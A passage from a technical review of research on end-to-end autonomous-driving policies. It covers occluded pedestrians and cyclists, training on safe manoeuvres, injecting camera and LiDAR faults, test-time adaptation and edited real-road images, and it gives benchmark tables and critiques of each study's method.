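| IDM-base | 42.2 (−42.2) | 51.5 (−42.9) | 92.5 (−92.5) |
| PDM-Closed | 66.7 (−48.5) | 59.1 (−53.6) | 92.1 (−92.1) |
| LatentDriver | 88.6 (+6.8) | 66.0 (+16.0) | 76.2 (+17.5) |

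PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, as expected of a planner that uses the extra time. The rate fell almost as much, by 52.3 points, in situations that were Reactive at every window, so the reference car could have avoided many of the crashes PDM-Closed had at one second.

LatentDriver collided more often when it had more time to respond. In 29 situations with a cyclist, it crashed when the window was three seconds but not when it was one second. In the one-second tests of these situations, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist appeared, so it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. In the 104 situations where it crashed at both window lengths, its typical lead was only 0.15 seconds. A low collision rate at one window length can therefore result from the car's timing rather than its response to the cyclist.

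In those 29 situations, LatentDriver typically didn't brake at all in the three-second test. Across all its cyclist runs, it braked hard in 25.9% of the one-second runs and 13.3% of the three-second runs. Runs with hard braking rarely ended in a collision, while about 90% of the runs without it did.

The windows differ in target speed as well as timing, because a target that appears later has to move faster to reach the contact point on time. A slower cyclist takes longer to cross the car's path, so an early car is less likely to pass first. This may explain part of LatentDriver's rise.

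The traffic is also replayed from recordings, so other vehicles cannot make room for the target. The target touched another road user in 124 of the 644 tests in the full closed-loop set. When Ma and colleagues excluded these tests, the trends for pedestrians and cyclists remained, but the number of Anticipatory vehicle tests fell from 31 to 6. Vehicle tests were already scarce because only 13.4% of requests for a vehicle test had a suitable hidden starting point.

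### Hidden hazards and visible hazards that go unused

To find out whether the blocked view caused a crash, Ma and colleagues ran each test in two versions. In the masked version, the planner received no data about road users who were out of sight. In the unoccluded version, the objects blocking the view became transparent but remained solid, so the planner received data about the target road user earlier. The table gives the percentage of Anticipatory tests that ended in a collision, weighted by how common each kind of test was.

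| Planner | Pedestrians, masked | Pedestrians, unoccluded | Cyclists, masked | Cyclists, unoccluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM-base | 100.0 | 7.2 | 100.0 | 26.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8 | 53.5 | 87.9 | 61.8 |
| LatentDriver | 73.9 | 73.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

IDM-base's collisions with pedestrians almost disappeared when its view was unobstructed, so the blocked view was its main problem. PDM-Closed also benefited from a clear view but still hit more than half of the targets, so it often failed to use the earlier warning. The clear view made no difference to LatentDriver.

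In some runs, the target moved only when the car approached, so changing the planner's speed could also change when the target moved. When Ma and colleagues repeated these runs with fixed timing, the unobstructed view still helped IDM-base and PDM-Closed.

Ma and colleagues suggest that LatentDriver did not benefit because of how it selects its input. Its input includes only road users within an area 80 metres long and 20 metres wide, centred on the car. A cyclist 15 metres to the side may be in plain view but missing from the input.

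The narrow input probably isn't the whole explanation. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s enters the area the input covers two seconds before reaching the middle of the car's lane. A car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 20 m in that time, and it could stop within that distance by braking at 2.5 m/s². Later training also removed most of LatentDriver's collisions in Reactive tests without changing its input, so the input must have been enough to avoid many of them.

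LatentDriver may be relying on a shortcut, although this has not been shown. It receives a record of its own recent actions, and a policy that copied them would also drive on without braking. But a lack of similar encounters in the training data could cause the same behaviour. To test for copying, researchers would have to change the record of past actions while keeping the cyclist in view.

A hazard can also become hidden after the policy has detected it. In *BeyondSight*, Papais (2026) shows SparseDrive dropping a road user from its scene once another vehicle hides it completely, then planning across that road user's path. BeyondSight keeps an estimate of the hidden road user's position and plans a wider gap. This one illustrated case points to a lack of memory rather than reliance on a misleading cue.

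### Planners that allow for hidden road users

An alternative is to design the planner to allow for hazards it cannot detect. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) always makes sure it can stop for a stationary vehicle that might be just beyond its view. In a simulated drive over a crest, it stopped in time for a hidden vehicle, while a version that accounted only for visible obstacles did not.

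Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, compared several such methods in CARLA. A parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed the road at 1 m/s, starting at random times. The researchers' own controller uses simulated drives to estimate Ψ, the chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds from the car's current position and speed. If Ψ falls below the required level 1 − ε, the controller chooses an acceleration that satisfies

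dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2 · (Ψ − (1 − ε))

For example, if the required chance is 0.95 and the current chance is 0.90, the car must slow down or otherwise act to raise Ψ by at least 0.01 per second.

The table gives the range of results from three combinations of starting distance and speed, with 50 trials for each.

| Controller | Trials without a collision (%) | Average travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' controller | 98–100 | 11.2–26.9 |
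| Brakes whenever there is any estimated risk | 98–100 | 22.6–55.5 |
| Always stops at the junction | 96–98 | 25.3–34.6 |
| Plans for the worst-case pedestrian | 82–94 | 27.5–38.3 |
| TransFuser | 53–80 | 8.3–33.8 |
| Holds a set speed | 74–100 | 9.3–32.7 |

TransFuser, the only learned policy in the comparison, was the least safe in all three settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scene differed from its training data. The test can't show how many of its crashes were avoidable, because the pedestrians appeared at random times. Random timing can also make a poor controller look safe. The controller that held its speed completed all 50 trials without a collision from one starting point, but only 74% from another. Wang and colleagues' controller also had an advantage because its risk estimates came from simulations of the same pedestrians it met in the test.

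Ma and colleagues compared anticipating hidden hazards with driving slowly. One version of their car-following planner accounted for possible hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes, while another set its desired speed to 30% of normal. In the Anticipatory pedestrian tests, the slow version collided less often (11.6% against 23.7%) and travelled farther in four seconds with the target removed (23.9 metres against 17.1). In the vehicle tests, the slow version also collided less often (11.1% against 16.0%) but travelled less far (36.7 metres against 49.3). Any planner said to anticipate hidden road users should therefore be compared with a slow one.

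### Training LatentDriver on safe manoeuvres

The safe manoeuvres that OnCue's search finds and records can also be used as training data. Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver further on an equal mix of these manoeuvres and ordinary recordings. They gave a control version the same amount of extra training on recordings alone. The first three result columns cover the 484 Reactive tests, which came from drives not used in this training. The last two cover all 644 tests. Results for the retrained versions are averages over three training runs.

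| Extra training | Hit the target (%) | Safe response (%) | Late or never met the target (%) | At-fault contact with others (%) | Distance in 8 s without the target (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 8.1 | 0.2 | 17.5 | 103.1 |
| Recordings only | 78.4 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 0.4 | 71.1 |
| Recordings and safe manoeuvres | 23.7 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 4.6 | 58.4 |

The safe manoeuvres cut collisions with the target by 54.8 percentage points compared with the control version. When no hazard was present, the new version made 12.7 metres (about 18%) less progress in eight seconds. It also hit other road users more often than the control did, though less often than the original LatentDriver.

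The car avoided the target in 76.3% of tests, but its response counted as safe in only 37.8%. A safe response also required the car to meet the target on time and avoid other crashes and road violations.

To test how much driving slowly would help by itself, Ma and colleagues scaled down the control version's movements until it covered the same distance as the new version did when no target was present. This produced 57% of the new version's reduction in collisions, but the new version still collided 23.5 percentage points less often than the slowed control. The comparison doesn't fully isolate a response to the target, because the new version may slow down mainly near parked vehicles, where hazards tend to appear. That would prevent more collisions than driving slowly everywhere.

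The gain was not limited to LatentDriver. The same training reduced collisions by 47.2 points for PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0.

Replayed traffic exaggerates one drawback of training on safe manoeuvres. In 148 natural encounters from recordings, LatentDriver's rate of contact with the other road user rose from 3.4% to 23.4% after this training. Most of the increase came from following traffic that couldn't brake when LatentDriver slowed down. When followers could brake, the rate fell to 4.1%. However, the retrained planner did hesitate more, stopping in about 29 of the 148 runs, compared with 4 for the control version.

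Part of that hesitation came from training examples in which the car responded to a hazard before the hazard was visible. These examples, like experts that react to hidden road users, can teach the planner to slow down for no visible reason. When Ma and colleagues used only examples with a realistic view, the planner travelled 65.1 metres in tests without a target, up from 58.4. It hit the target in 26.9% of Reactive tests, slightly more than before.

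### Paired scenes without the pedestrian

Training a policy on scenes with emerging pedestrians can create a new shortcut. If every parked vehicle in the new data hides a pedestrian, the policy can learn to brake at parked vehicles. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) guard against this by pairing each scene with a control scene that has the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

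The scenes combine nuScenes recordings with inserted 3D models of parked vehicles and pedestrians. A rule-based expert supplied the correct driving. In both scenes of a pair, it slows to 4 m/s before reaching the parked vehicle. If a pedestrian appears, it brakes after a half-second reaction delay. In the control scene, it drives on.

The pedestrian appears when the car is between 1.10 and 2.00 seconds from a collision. If that time is d seconds, the car is 4d metres away. It travels two metres during the reaction delay and must stop one metre short, so it has 4d − 3 metres for braking. The required deceleration is

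a = 4² / (2(4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3)

This gives a required deceleration of 5.7 m/s² at 1.10 seconds and 1.6 m/s² at 2.00 seconds. A car that has slowed to 4 m/s can therefore avoid a collision in every scene, though the hardest ones need firm braking.

After each round of training, Luo and colleagues tested the model on a fixed set of scenes and generated more examples at the timings where it still failed. They also mixed in ordinary recordings so that the model would keep its existing skills. The table shows open-loop results, as percentages, on separate test scenes before and after five rounds.

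| Model | Plans without a collision | Slowed before the pedestrian appeared | Shortened the plan when the pedestrian appeared | Progress in control scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 26.1 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 75.1 |
| AutoVLA, after | 57.9 | 57.5 | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| ReCogDrive, before | 39.0 | 29.7 | 4.5 | 88.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after | 76.5 | 63.1 | 18.5 | 73.3 |
| LAW, before | 96.7 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
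| LAW, after | 79.1 | 87.2 | 55.0 | 87.2 |

The control scenes help identify planners that avoid collisions only because they barely move. LAW, a camera-based planner without a language model, was one of these before the extra training. Almost all its plans avoided a collision, but its progress in the control scenes was 11.3% of the expert's.

Removing the control scenes from ReCogDrive's training had a similar effect. With the same amount of training, its share of collision-free plans rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress in the control scenes fell from 66.9% to 22.4%. The rate of unnecessary braking rose only from 0.3% to 5.0%, so measuring that alone would have missed most of the problem.

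Control scenes did not make the two VLA models respond well to the pedestrian. The fourth column of figures in the table compares progress with the expert's, while the third compares the two scenes in each pair at the moment the pedestrian appears. With the pedestrian present, ReCogDrive's plan was more than a metre shorter in only 18.5% of pairs, and AutoVLA's in only 11.5%. Most of the models' improvement came from slowing down earlier, as the expert did in both scenes.

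Slowing near a parked vehicle is sensible, but it may also mean that the models now use the vehicle as their main cue. The control scenes discourage the models from braking more than the expert does, but not from approaching slowly as the expert does. A further test could have the pedestrian step out where no vehicle is parked.

The timing of the pedestrian's appearance also affected what ReCogDrive learned. When Luo and colleagues stopped checking that pedestrians in the training examples appeared at the intended time and were recognisable, the share of ReCogDrive's plans without a collision rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. But the share of pairs in which it responded to the pedestrian's appearance fell from 16.5% to 9.5%, and it made less progress in the control scenes. The poorly timed examples had apparently taught it to be more cautious in general.

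The open-loop training made AutoVLA worse in closed-loop driving, raising its pedestrian collision rate from 35.6% to 74.9%. Luo and colleagues then trained the models in closed loop with a method like DAgger. After two rounds, AutoVLA's collision rate was 12.3%, and it passed safely in 78.5% of runs. ReCogDrive's collision rate fell from 43.6% to 9.8% with the open-loop training, then to 4.9% with the closed-loop rounds. After this training, both models made more than 90% of the expert's progress in the control scenes, so stopping at every parked vehicle cannot explain these results.

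Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size van on a closed track, with a child-sized dummy emerging from behind a parked vehicle. It passed safely in one of five trials before the extra training, four of five after the open-loop rounds and two of five after the closed-loop rounds. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance. After the open-loop rounds, the van was typically travelling at 2.87 m/s when the dummy appeared, compared with 3.98 m/s before the extra training, and it never came to a complete stop.

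## Sensor noise and sensor faults in closed-loop driving

Mud on a camera lens can hide a pedestrian as completely as a parked van can, but only the van blocks the LiDAR too. Unlike occlusion tests, sensor-fault tests can therefore show whether a policy that loses the critical cue in one sensor will use it in another.

A policy should slow down if no sensor still registers the pedestrian, and keeping its speed means it hasn't allowed for what its sensors may be missing. If the LiDAR still registers the pedestrian, the policy should brake, and driving on means it hasn't used data it had. Both failures can lead to the same crash, so a fall in Driving Score doesn't show which one occurred.

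### Injecting faults between the sensor and the policy

In a simulator, a program can damage each camera image before passing it to the policy. The policy's action then moves the car, and the program damages the next image too. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes this procedure in CARLA. The experiments recorded drives with clean images and repeated them with faults, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. They excluded lens flare because it depends on the sun's position and has to shift as the car turns.

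*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by root cause into hardware (dead pixels, a weakening laser), environment (rain, glare, mud), calibration (a sensor drifting out of alignment), software (errors in the sensor's own processing) and combinations of these. Heat counts as a hardware fault if it deforms a part, and as a calibration fault if it makes the alignment drift. The paper's software has 94 routines for corrupting sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Each has four severity levels, and a fault can last for a whole recording or a short burst of frames. The paper demonstrates the routines on recorded sensor data, not on a driving policy.

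The cause matters to an engineer who has to repair the sensor. For a policy, what matters is which information the fault removes.

| Fault | How software imitates it | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random values to pixels or LiDAR cells | Large shapes |
| Blur | Smears the image, often in one direction | Colours and large objects |
| Glare | Adds a bright spot with a halo and clips the brightest values | The rest of the image |
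| Fog | Fades each pixel towards grey according to its distance | Nearby objects |
| Dirt on the lens | Darkens and blurs a patch | The rest of the image |
| Lost LiDAR points | Deletes distant points or a whole wedge of the scan | The camera image |
| Dead channel | Replaces the whole frame with black, white or meaningless data | The other sensors |

The usual fog formula is I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd), where I is the foggy pixel, J the clean pixel, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β the fog's density. With β = 0.03 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. Fog therefore obscures distant objects more than close ones, which leaves less time to react.

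Faults can also make the car misjudge its own position. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of this, adding a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the true position. It also adds a similar error to the car's heading and blurs the images. The table shows the five levels of corruption and the average distance between UniAD's plans and the recorded path in nuScenes, which is 0.94 metres on clean data.

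| Level | Position error σ (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Implied speed error (m/s) | UniAD's distance from recorded path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5.7 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 11.3 | 4.05 |

The speed column is calculated from the model. Subtracting two positions half a second apart combines two independent errors, which gives a speed error of √2 · σ / 0.5. At level 5, this is about 40 km/h, which would badly mislead a policy that relies on its own past motion. Real positioning errors tend to persist from one moment to the next and partly cancel in the subtraction, so the real speed error is probably smaller.

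### Was the information missing or unused?

A useful control is to move the same damage to another part of the image. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) took 691 nuScenes scenes with a road user on or near the path the human driver then took. They placed the same glare or simulated dirt either over that road user or at the same height near the side of the image. If only the overall loss of image quality mattered, both versions should change the plan equally.

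Damage at the side of the camera image left the plans of three vision-language-action (VLA) models almost unchanged, but damage covering the road user altered them. AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept or increased their speed, and AutoVLA's collision rate rose, while Qwen-Drive slowed down. In one scene, a dark patch over a pedestrian 11.6 metres ahead led to a plan to accelerate along a path that reached the pedestrian.

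The models had evidently been using the image, since hiding one part of it changed the plan, but two of them were not cautious about a part of the road they could no longer see. The control is imperfect because a patch over a road user in the lane also hides more of the lane than a patch at the side does. Qwen-Drive's caution was also limited, since its collision rate rose in fog, which degrades the whole image without hiding any one region.

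Another control is to restore the lost information. Guo and Song stored the last clean frame from each camera and used it to fill in the damaged area, or to replace the whole image if more than a quarter of it was damaged. Without retraining, each model had fewer collisions under the faults that had harmed it. Faults also had little effect on safety when they began suddenly and the earlier frames in the model's input were still clean. Images of the road from a second or two earlier can therefore make up for much of the loss. However, the tests used single plans on recorded frames, and a stored image would become less useful as the car moved on.

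When a test damages one of a policy's two kinds of sensor, the natural control is a policy that has only the other kind. If a LiDAR-only policy brakes for an obstacle and a policy with LiDAR and a damaged camera does not, the second policy had the information it needed and failed to use it. Traffic lights need separate treatment because LiDAR cannot distinguish red from green. A policy with a blacked-out camera can still use LiDAR to avoid a parked car, but not to determine when to stop at a traffic light.

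### Damaging the camera, the LiDAR or both on Longest6

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining camera and LiDAR data on CARLA's 36 Longest6 routes. They used eight camera faults, including blackout, noise, glare, dirt, darkness and motion blur, and five LiDAR faults, including missing distant points, a blocked wedge and false returns from dust. The faults affected the camera, the LiDAR or both. For each route, they drew one fault per affected sensor at random and applied it to every frame. The table gives the average DS and the standard deviation over three runs of all the routes.

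| Policy | Camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 ± 6.1 | – | – |
| LiDAR only | – | 16.8 ± 6.5 | – |
| Both sensors, fixed equal weights | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF (the proposed policy) | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

Tao and colleagues do not report scores for the same policies with both sensors working, so the table shows how the policies compare under faults but not how much the faults lowered each policy's score. The table also omits the LiDAR-only policy's score with an intact LiDAR, which would show how well a car can drive these routes when it ignores a damaged camera.

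TransFuser generally kept driving. With both sensors damaged, it completed 77.4% of the route on average. A policy that stopped when its data was poor would have completed much less. TransFuser's penalty factor was 0.34, about what two collisions with vehicles would produce (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36). Without clean runs or driving speeds, we cannot tell whether TransFuser slowed down.

Tao and colleagues conclude that TransFuser relies more on its camera than on its LiDAR, because its DS was 4.3 points lower with the camera damaged than with the LiDAR damaged. That difference is smaller than the spread between runs, and even a larger one would be hard to interpret because the camera and LiDAR faults were not equally severe. The faults also ranged from total blackout to a slight colour shift, so an average over routes can't show which ones caused the crashes. In the examples Tao and colleagues examined,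 faults affecting the whole frame tended to make the comparison policy drive off the road, while local faults led to collisions. In one drive in simulated darkness, TransFuser's camera network labelled gravel as road and the car left the road on a bend.

### Weighting each sensor by its reliability

VG-SAF tries to detect the damaged parts of each sensor's view and reduce their influence before planning a path:

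1. During training, a program damages the input and records how badly it has damaged each pixel or LiDAR cell, from M = 0 (untouched) to M = 1 (destroyed).
2. The camera and LiDAR networks learn to estimate an uncertainty V for each part of their view. The target is V = V_clean · e^(αM). With α = 3, a destroyed pixel should get about 20 times the uncertainty of a clean one, and a half-damaged pixel about 4.5 times.
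3. The policy multiplies each part of its internal features by e^(−ηV), where it learns η in training. If η were 0.1, a part with V = 1 would keep 90% of its strength and one with V = 20 would keep 14%.
4. The policy then divides its trust between the two sensors according to their overall uncertainty, giving each at least 15%.

VG-SAF scored 10.5 points more than TransFuser with the camera damaged, 8.5 more with the LiDAR damaged and 13.7 more with both damaged. Each gain is larger than the standard deviation of either policy's runs. However, if the runs are treated as independent, the gains are about 1.9, 1.7 and 2.6 times their standard errors, and with only three runs per policy the usual threshold for significance is about 2.8. VG-SAF scored higher in all three conditions, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

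Even if the improvement is real, the weighting may not fully explain it. VG-SAF was trained on inputs damaged by the same set of faults used in the test, although the test's routes, random draws and some severities were new. Tao and colleagues state that all the policies used the same training data and basic networks, but not whether the others were also trained on damaged versions of that data.

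A more direct test of the weighting switched off parts of it in the trained policy. With about half of both inputs destroyed, the typical error in the planned path was 1.3 metres with no weighting, 0.4 metres with the division of trust alone and 0.3 metres with both parts. But the policy had learned to plan from weighted features, so removing the weights may have disrupted it in ways that would not affect a policy trained without them. The test also measured path errors rather than crashes.

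With 90% of the camera's view destroyed and the LiDAR intact, the average weight on camera features fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, while the weight on LiDAR features rose from 0.25 to 0.34. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose. The weights add up to a fixed total, so reducing one sensor's weight increases the other's share, even if the other sensor is also damaged.

VG-SAF is therefore designed mainly for cases where some useful information survives. For cases where none does, the policy also estimates the overall uncertainty of its path. Tao and colleagues suggest that a separate controller could use this estimate as a signal to slow down, but they did not test one.

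### Adapting a policy while it drives

VG-SAF has to learn about faults in advance. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a trained policy during the drive, when nobody can supply the correct action. Fang and colleagues' method uses two signals in place of the correct action.

One is the confidence of the policy's object detector. For a detection with confidence q, the method reduces the entropy

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

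which is 0.67 for a hesitant q of 0.6 and 0.20 for a confident q of 0.95. Noise tends to make detections hesitant, and lowering the entropy makes them decisive again, but not necessarily correct. A faintly detected pedestrian with a confidence of 0.4 has the same entropy as one at 0.6, and the quickest way to reduce it is to push the confidence towards zero.

The other signal is the squared distance between the car's current position and the position that the policy, given the previous frame, would have predicted for this moment. The method adds this distance to the entropy and adjusts the policy to reduce the total. It changes only the scale and offset values in some of the network's normalisation layers, on average about 0.01% of all parameters, and takes about 20 milliseconds per frame.

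Small errors in these adjustments could build up over a drive. The method therefore keeps a running average of recent settings, limits how far a new setting can move from that average, and accepts a change only if it improves the position prediction.

Fang and colleagues tested five policies on ten Bench2Drive routes with the strongest of five levels of random noise.

| Policy | DS, clean | DS, noisy | DS, noisy and adapted | Lost DS recovered | Routes with a collision: clean / noisy / adapted |
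|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 30% | 50% / 70% / 70% |
| TCP | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 160% | 60% / 70% / 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 11% | 20% / 80% / 80% |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 40% | 30% / 70% / 40% |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 28% | 20% / 40% / 30% |

Adaptation raised every score, by 5.7 points on average, but recovered less than half of the lost performance. The reported gains are probably too high, because where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best adapted score, which favours lucky results. One route accounts for ten percentage points of the collision rate. TCP's recovery of 160% means only that it scored slightly better with noise and adaptation than with clean images.

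Without the adaptation, TCP lost only 2.4 points under noise, which could mean that it copes well with noise or that it made little use of its images. Aghajanzadeh's baseline, which ignores every sensor and steers towards the target point, reached 48.6 on ten Bench2Drive routes, not far below TCP's 52.1. TransFuser++ fell to 50.0 and collided on seven routes instead of three, although image noise leaves LiDAR data intact. Since LiDAR detects most things a car can hit, this suggests that TransFuser++ did not fully use the LiDAR data. Misread traffic lights could also have caused some of the extra collisions.

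The clearest cases of adaptation making matters worse come from recorded frames, where a human driver controlled the car. Under strong noise, UniAD's collision rate was 0.95% without adaptation and 0.72% with full adaptation, but 0.96% when the method accepted every change without checking it and 0.99% when it used only the position signal. With all the safeguards removed, SparseDrive's planned path was less accurate between frames 21 and 25 of a scene than it was without adaptation.

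Errors in the reported position also make the method less effective, because it learns from that position. At levels 1 to 3 of the position-error model, adaptation removed 58–72% of the error that the faults had added to UniAD's path. It removed 4% at level 4 and nothing at level 5.

Closed-loop driving may weaken the position signal in another way. On recorded frames, as in other open-loop tests, the human driver's braking gives the policy a hint. When the policy drives, the position mostly reflects the policy's last plan. If the policy fails to brake and the car drives on as planned, the prediction is accurate, so the signal gives no reason to change. The signal might even favor continuing the past motion. Fang and colleagues did not test the two signals separately in closed loop, so it is unclear whether this happens.

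### Does training on some faults help with others?

The simplest remedy is to include damaged images in the training data. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps with faults absent from training. They trained two versions of ReCogDrive's planner by imitation, one on clean images only and the other on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images. They then trained both with the same reinforcement learning on clean images.

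The results come from NAVSIM, where the policy makes one four-second plan from a recorded scene and a simulator simulates the car following it. Other road users don't react, and the policy gets no feedback on its plan, so errors caused by a damaged image can't compound as they would in closed-loop driving. The table shows how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, each version lost under each fault.

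| Fault | Loss after clean training | Loss after training with blur and dimming |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (in training) | 4.42 | 1.40 |
| Dimming (in training) | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Motion blur | 2.82 | 1.25 |
| Heavy image compression | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Random noise | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Fog | 2.63 | 1.99 |
| Rain | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| Snow | 5.30 | 5.03 |
| Overexposure | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Training on blur helped most with motion blur, the most similar corruption. It helped next most with fog, perhaps because fog also removes fine detail, and hardly changed scores under rain, snow and overexposure. Both versions scored about 91 on clean images, so the training did not reduce performance there.

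A policy may need to change how it processes images before it can benefit from training on a wider range of faults. In these experiments, only ReCogDrive's planner learned, while its image-processing part stayed fixed. When Fu and colleagues added motion blur, compression and noise to the training of a larger model, its robustness improved only if they also trained the image-processing part.

A policy's score on clean images poorly predicted its robustness. Among 11 models, snow reversed the ranking within 17 of the 55 possible pairs. AutoVLA scored 89.5 on clean images and 59.2 in fog.

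NAVSIM's scoring complicates the interpretation of these losses, because it penalises the response that missing information calls for. The score is

100 · NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Suppose a policy can't see through fog and slows down, halving its progress score from 0.8 to 0.4. If nothing else changes, it loses 100 · 5 · 0.4 / 12, or about 17 points, which is more than any loss in the table. A policy that drives into the fog at full speed loses nothing unless its plan is unsafe.

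Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on this kind of score undid some of the benefit of training on damaged images. Blur and dimming lowered the score by an average of 0.38 points after imitation learning and 0.84 after reinforcement learning. Under blur, the plans became less safe in time to collision and at-fault collisions but made slightly more progress. The reinforcement learning had used clean images, where driving ahead is usually rewarded, and the policy kept driving ahead when its view was poor.

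A small loss can also be misleading. Before reinforcement learning, NoRD, a VLA model, lost only 0.30 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise, less than any other model in the comparison. Its score on clean images was also among the lowest, at 76.6. Fu and colleagues replaced every image with plain grey and found that NoRD made little use of its camera, so damaging the images had little effect.

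## Checks on recorded frames and a real car

Most of the evidence about shortcuts comes from simulated driving. A policy that hits a pedestrian in CARLA may do so because of the simulator's graphics or repetitive scripts, so the crash might not happen on a real street. To check this, researchers have edited images recorded on real roads and, less often, let a policy steer a real car.

### Removing a pedestrian or darkening the image

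*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a September 2026 paper from researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured how far each of two edits to a recorded frame moved the plans of six released policies. One edit removed a pedestrian near the car's path. The other kept the pedestrian but made the frame look like a night image by darkening it, dulling the colours and adding a blue tint and noise.

A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the darkened ones, so the edits mostly worked as intended. To see whether the filled-in patch itself affected the plans, the researchers pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches moved the plans 5–17% as far as removing a pedestrian did.

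Each plan covers 2.5 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The distance between two plans X and Y is the average gap between their positions at the same moments:

D(X, Y) = (1/n) Σₜ ‖Xₜ − Yₜ‖

The two displacements are

F = D(plan for the original image, plan with the pedestrian removed)

I = D(plan for the original image, plan for the darkened image)

When a pedestrian is in the car's path, F should be large, because a driver would brake or steer for a person but not for an empty road. I should be small, because the road and everyone on it are the same in both images. F should therefore be greater than I. If I is greater, the brightness of the image affects the plan more than a person in the way does. If a car moving at 8 m/s brakes evenly to a stop over the 2.5 seconds instead of driving on, F is about 3.4 metres. If the pedestrian is well clear of the path, both displacements should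 be close to zero, and it matters little which is larger.

The table shows results for frames from nuScenes. LTF is related to TransFuser but doesn't use LiDAR. The last two columns give the share of plans that hit the pedestrian when the researchers set the policy's speed input to 8 m/s.

| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | Average F ÷ average I | Change in planned speed when darkened | Collisions, pedestrian visible (%) | Collisions, pedestrian removed (%) |
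|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | +37% | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | +12% | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −8% | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | +16% | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | −0.3% | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | −2% | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Darkening the image moved every policy's plans at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. This may be partly because darkening changes every pixel and produces an image unlike the training data, whereas removing a pedestrian changes a small area. A careful driver might also change speed at night, but by slowing down. Three of the policies planned to go faster, and their paths passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six with LiDAR, slowed down and kept a little more distance.

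Each policy's collision rate changed by less than four percentage points when the pedestrian was visible, and the rates for SimLingo and AutoVLA rose slightly. DiffusionDrive's collision rate seems to be low mainly because it planned only half the distance a human driver covered. Planned distance doesn't fully explain the differences between policies, though, because AutoVLA collided almost three times as often as Alpamayo-1.5 even though they planned similar distances.

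### Fifteen cases of avoidance in 787

The researchers also counted how often a policy clearly avoided the pedestrian in 246 scenes recorded in Singapore, taken from the data behind the NAVSIM benchmark. A response counted as avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 metres and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 metres. F also had to exceed I wherever a plan for the darkened image existed.

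The car was standing still in most of these recordings, so an unchanged plan was usually correct. The researchers therefore ran each scene again with the stated speed set to 4 and then 8 m/s. Six policies at three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian then walked. Only 15 of these (1.9%) counted as avoidance. The recorded speeds alone gave one case of avoidance in 53, so the artificial speeds didn't create this result.

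The rule probably misses some proper stops, because it averages clearance over the whole plan. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead of a car moving at 8 m/s. If the car drives straight through without slowing, its average distance from the pedestrian over 2.5 seconds is 5.0 metres. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and stops two metres short, the average is only 4.1 metres, so the stop would not count as avoidance.

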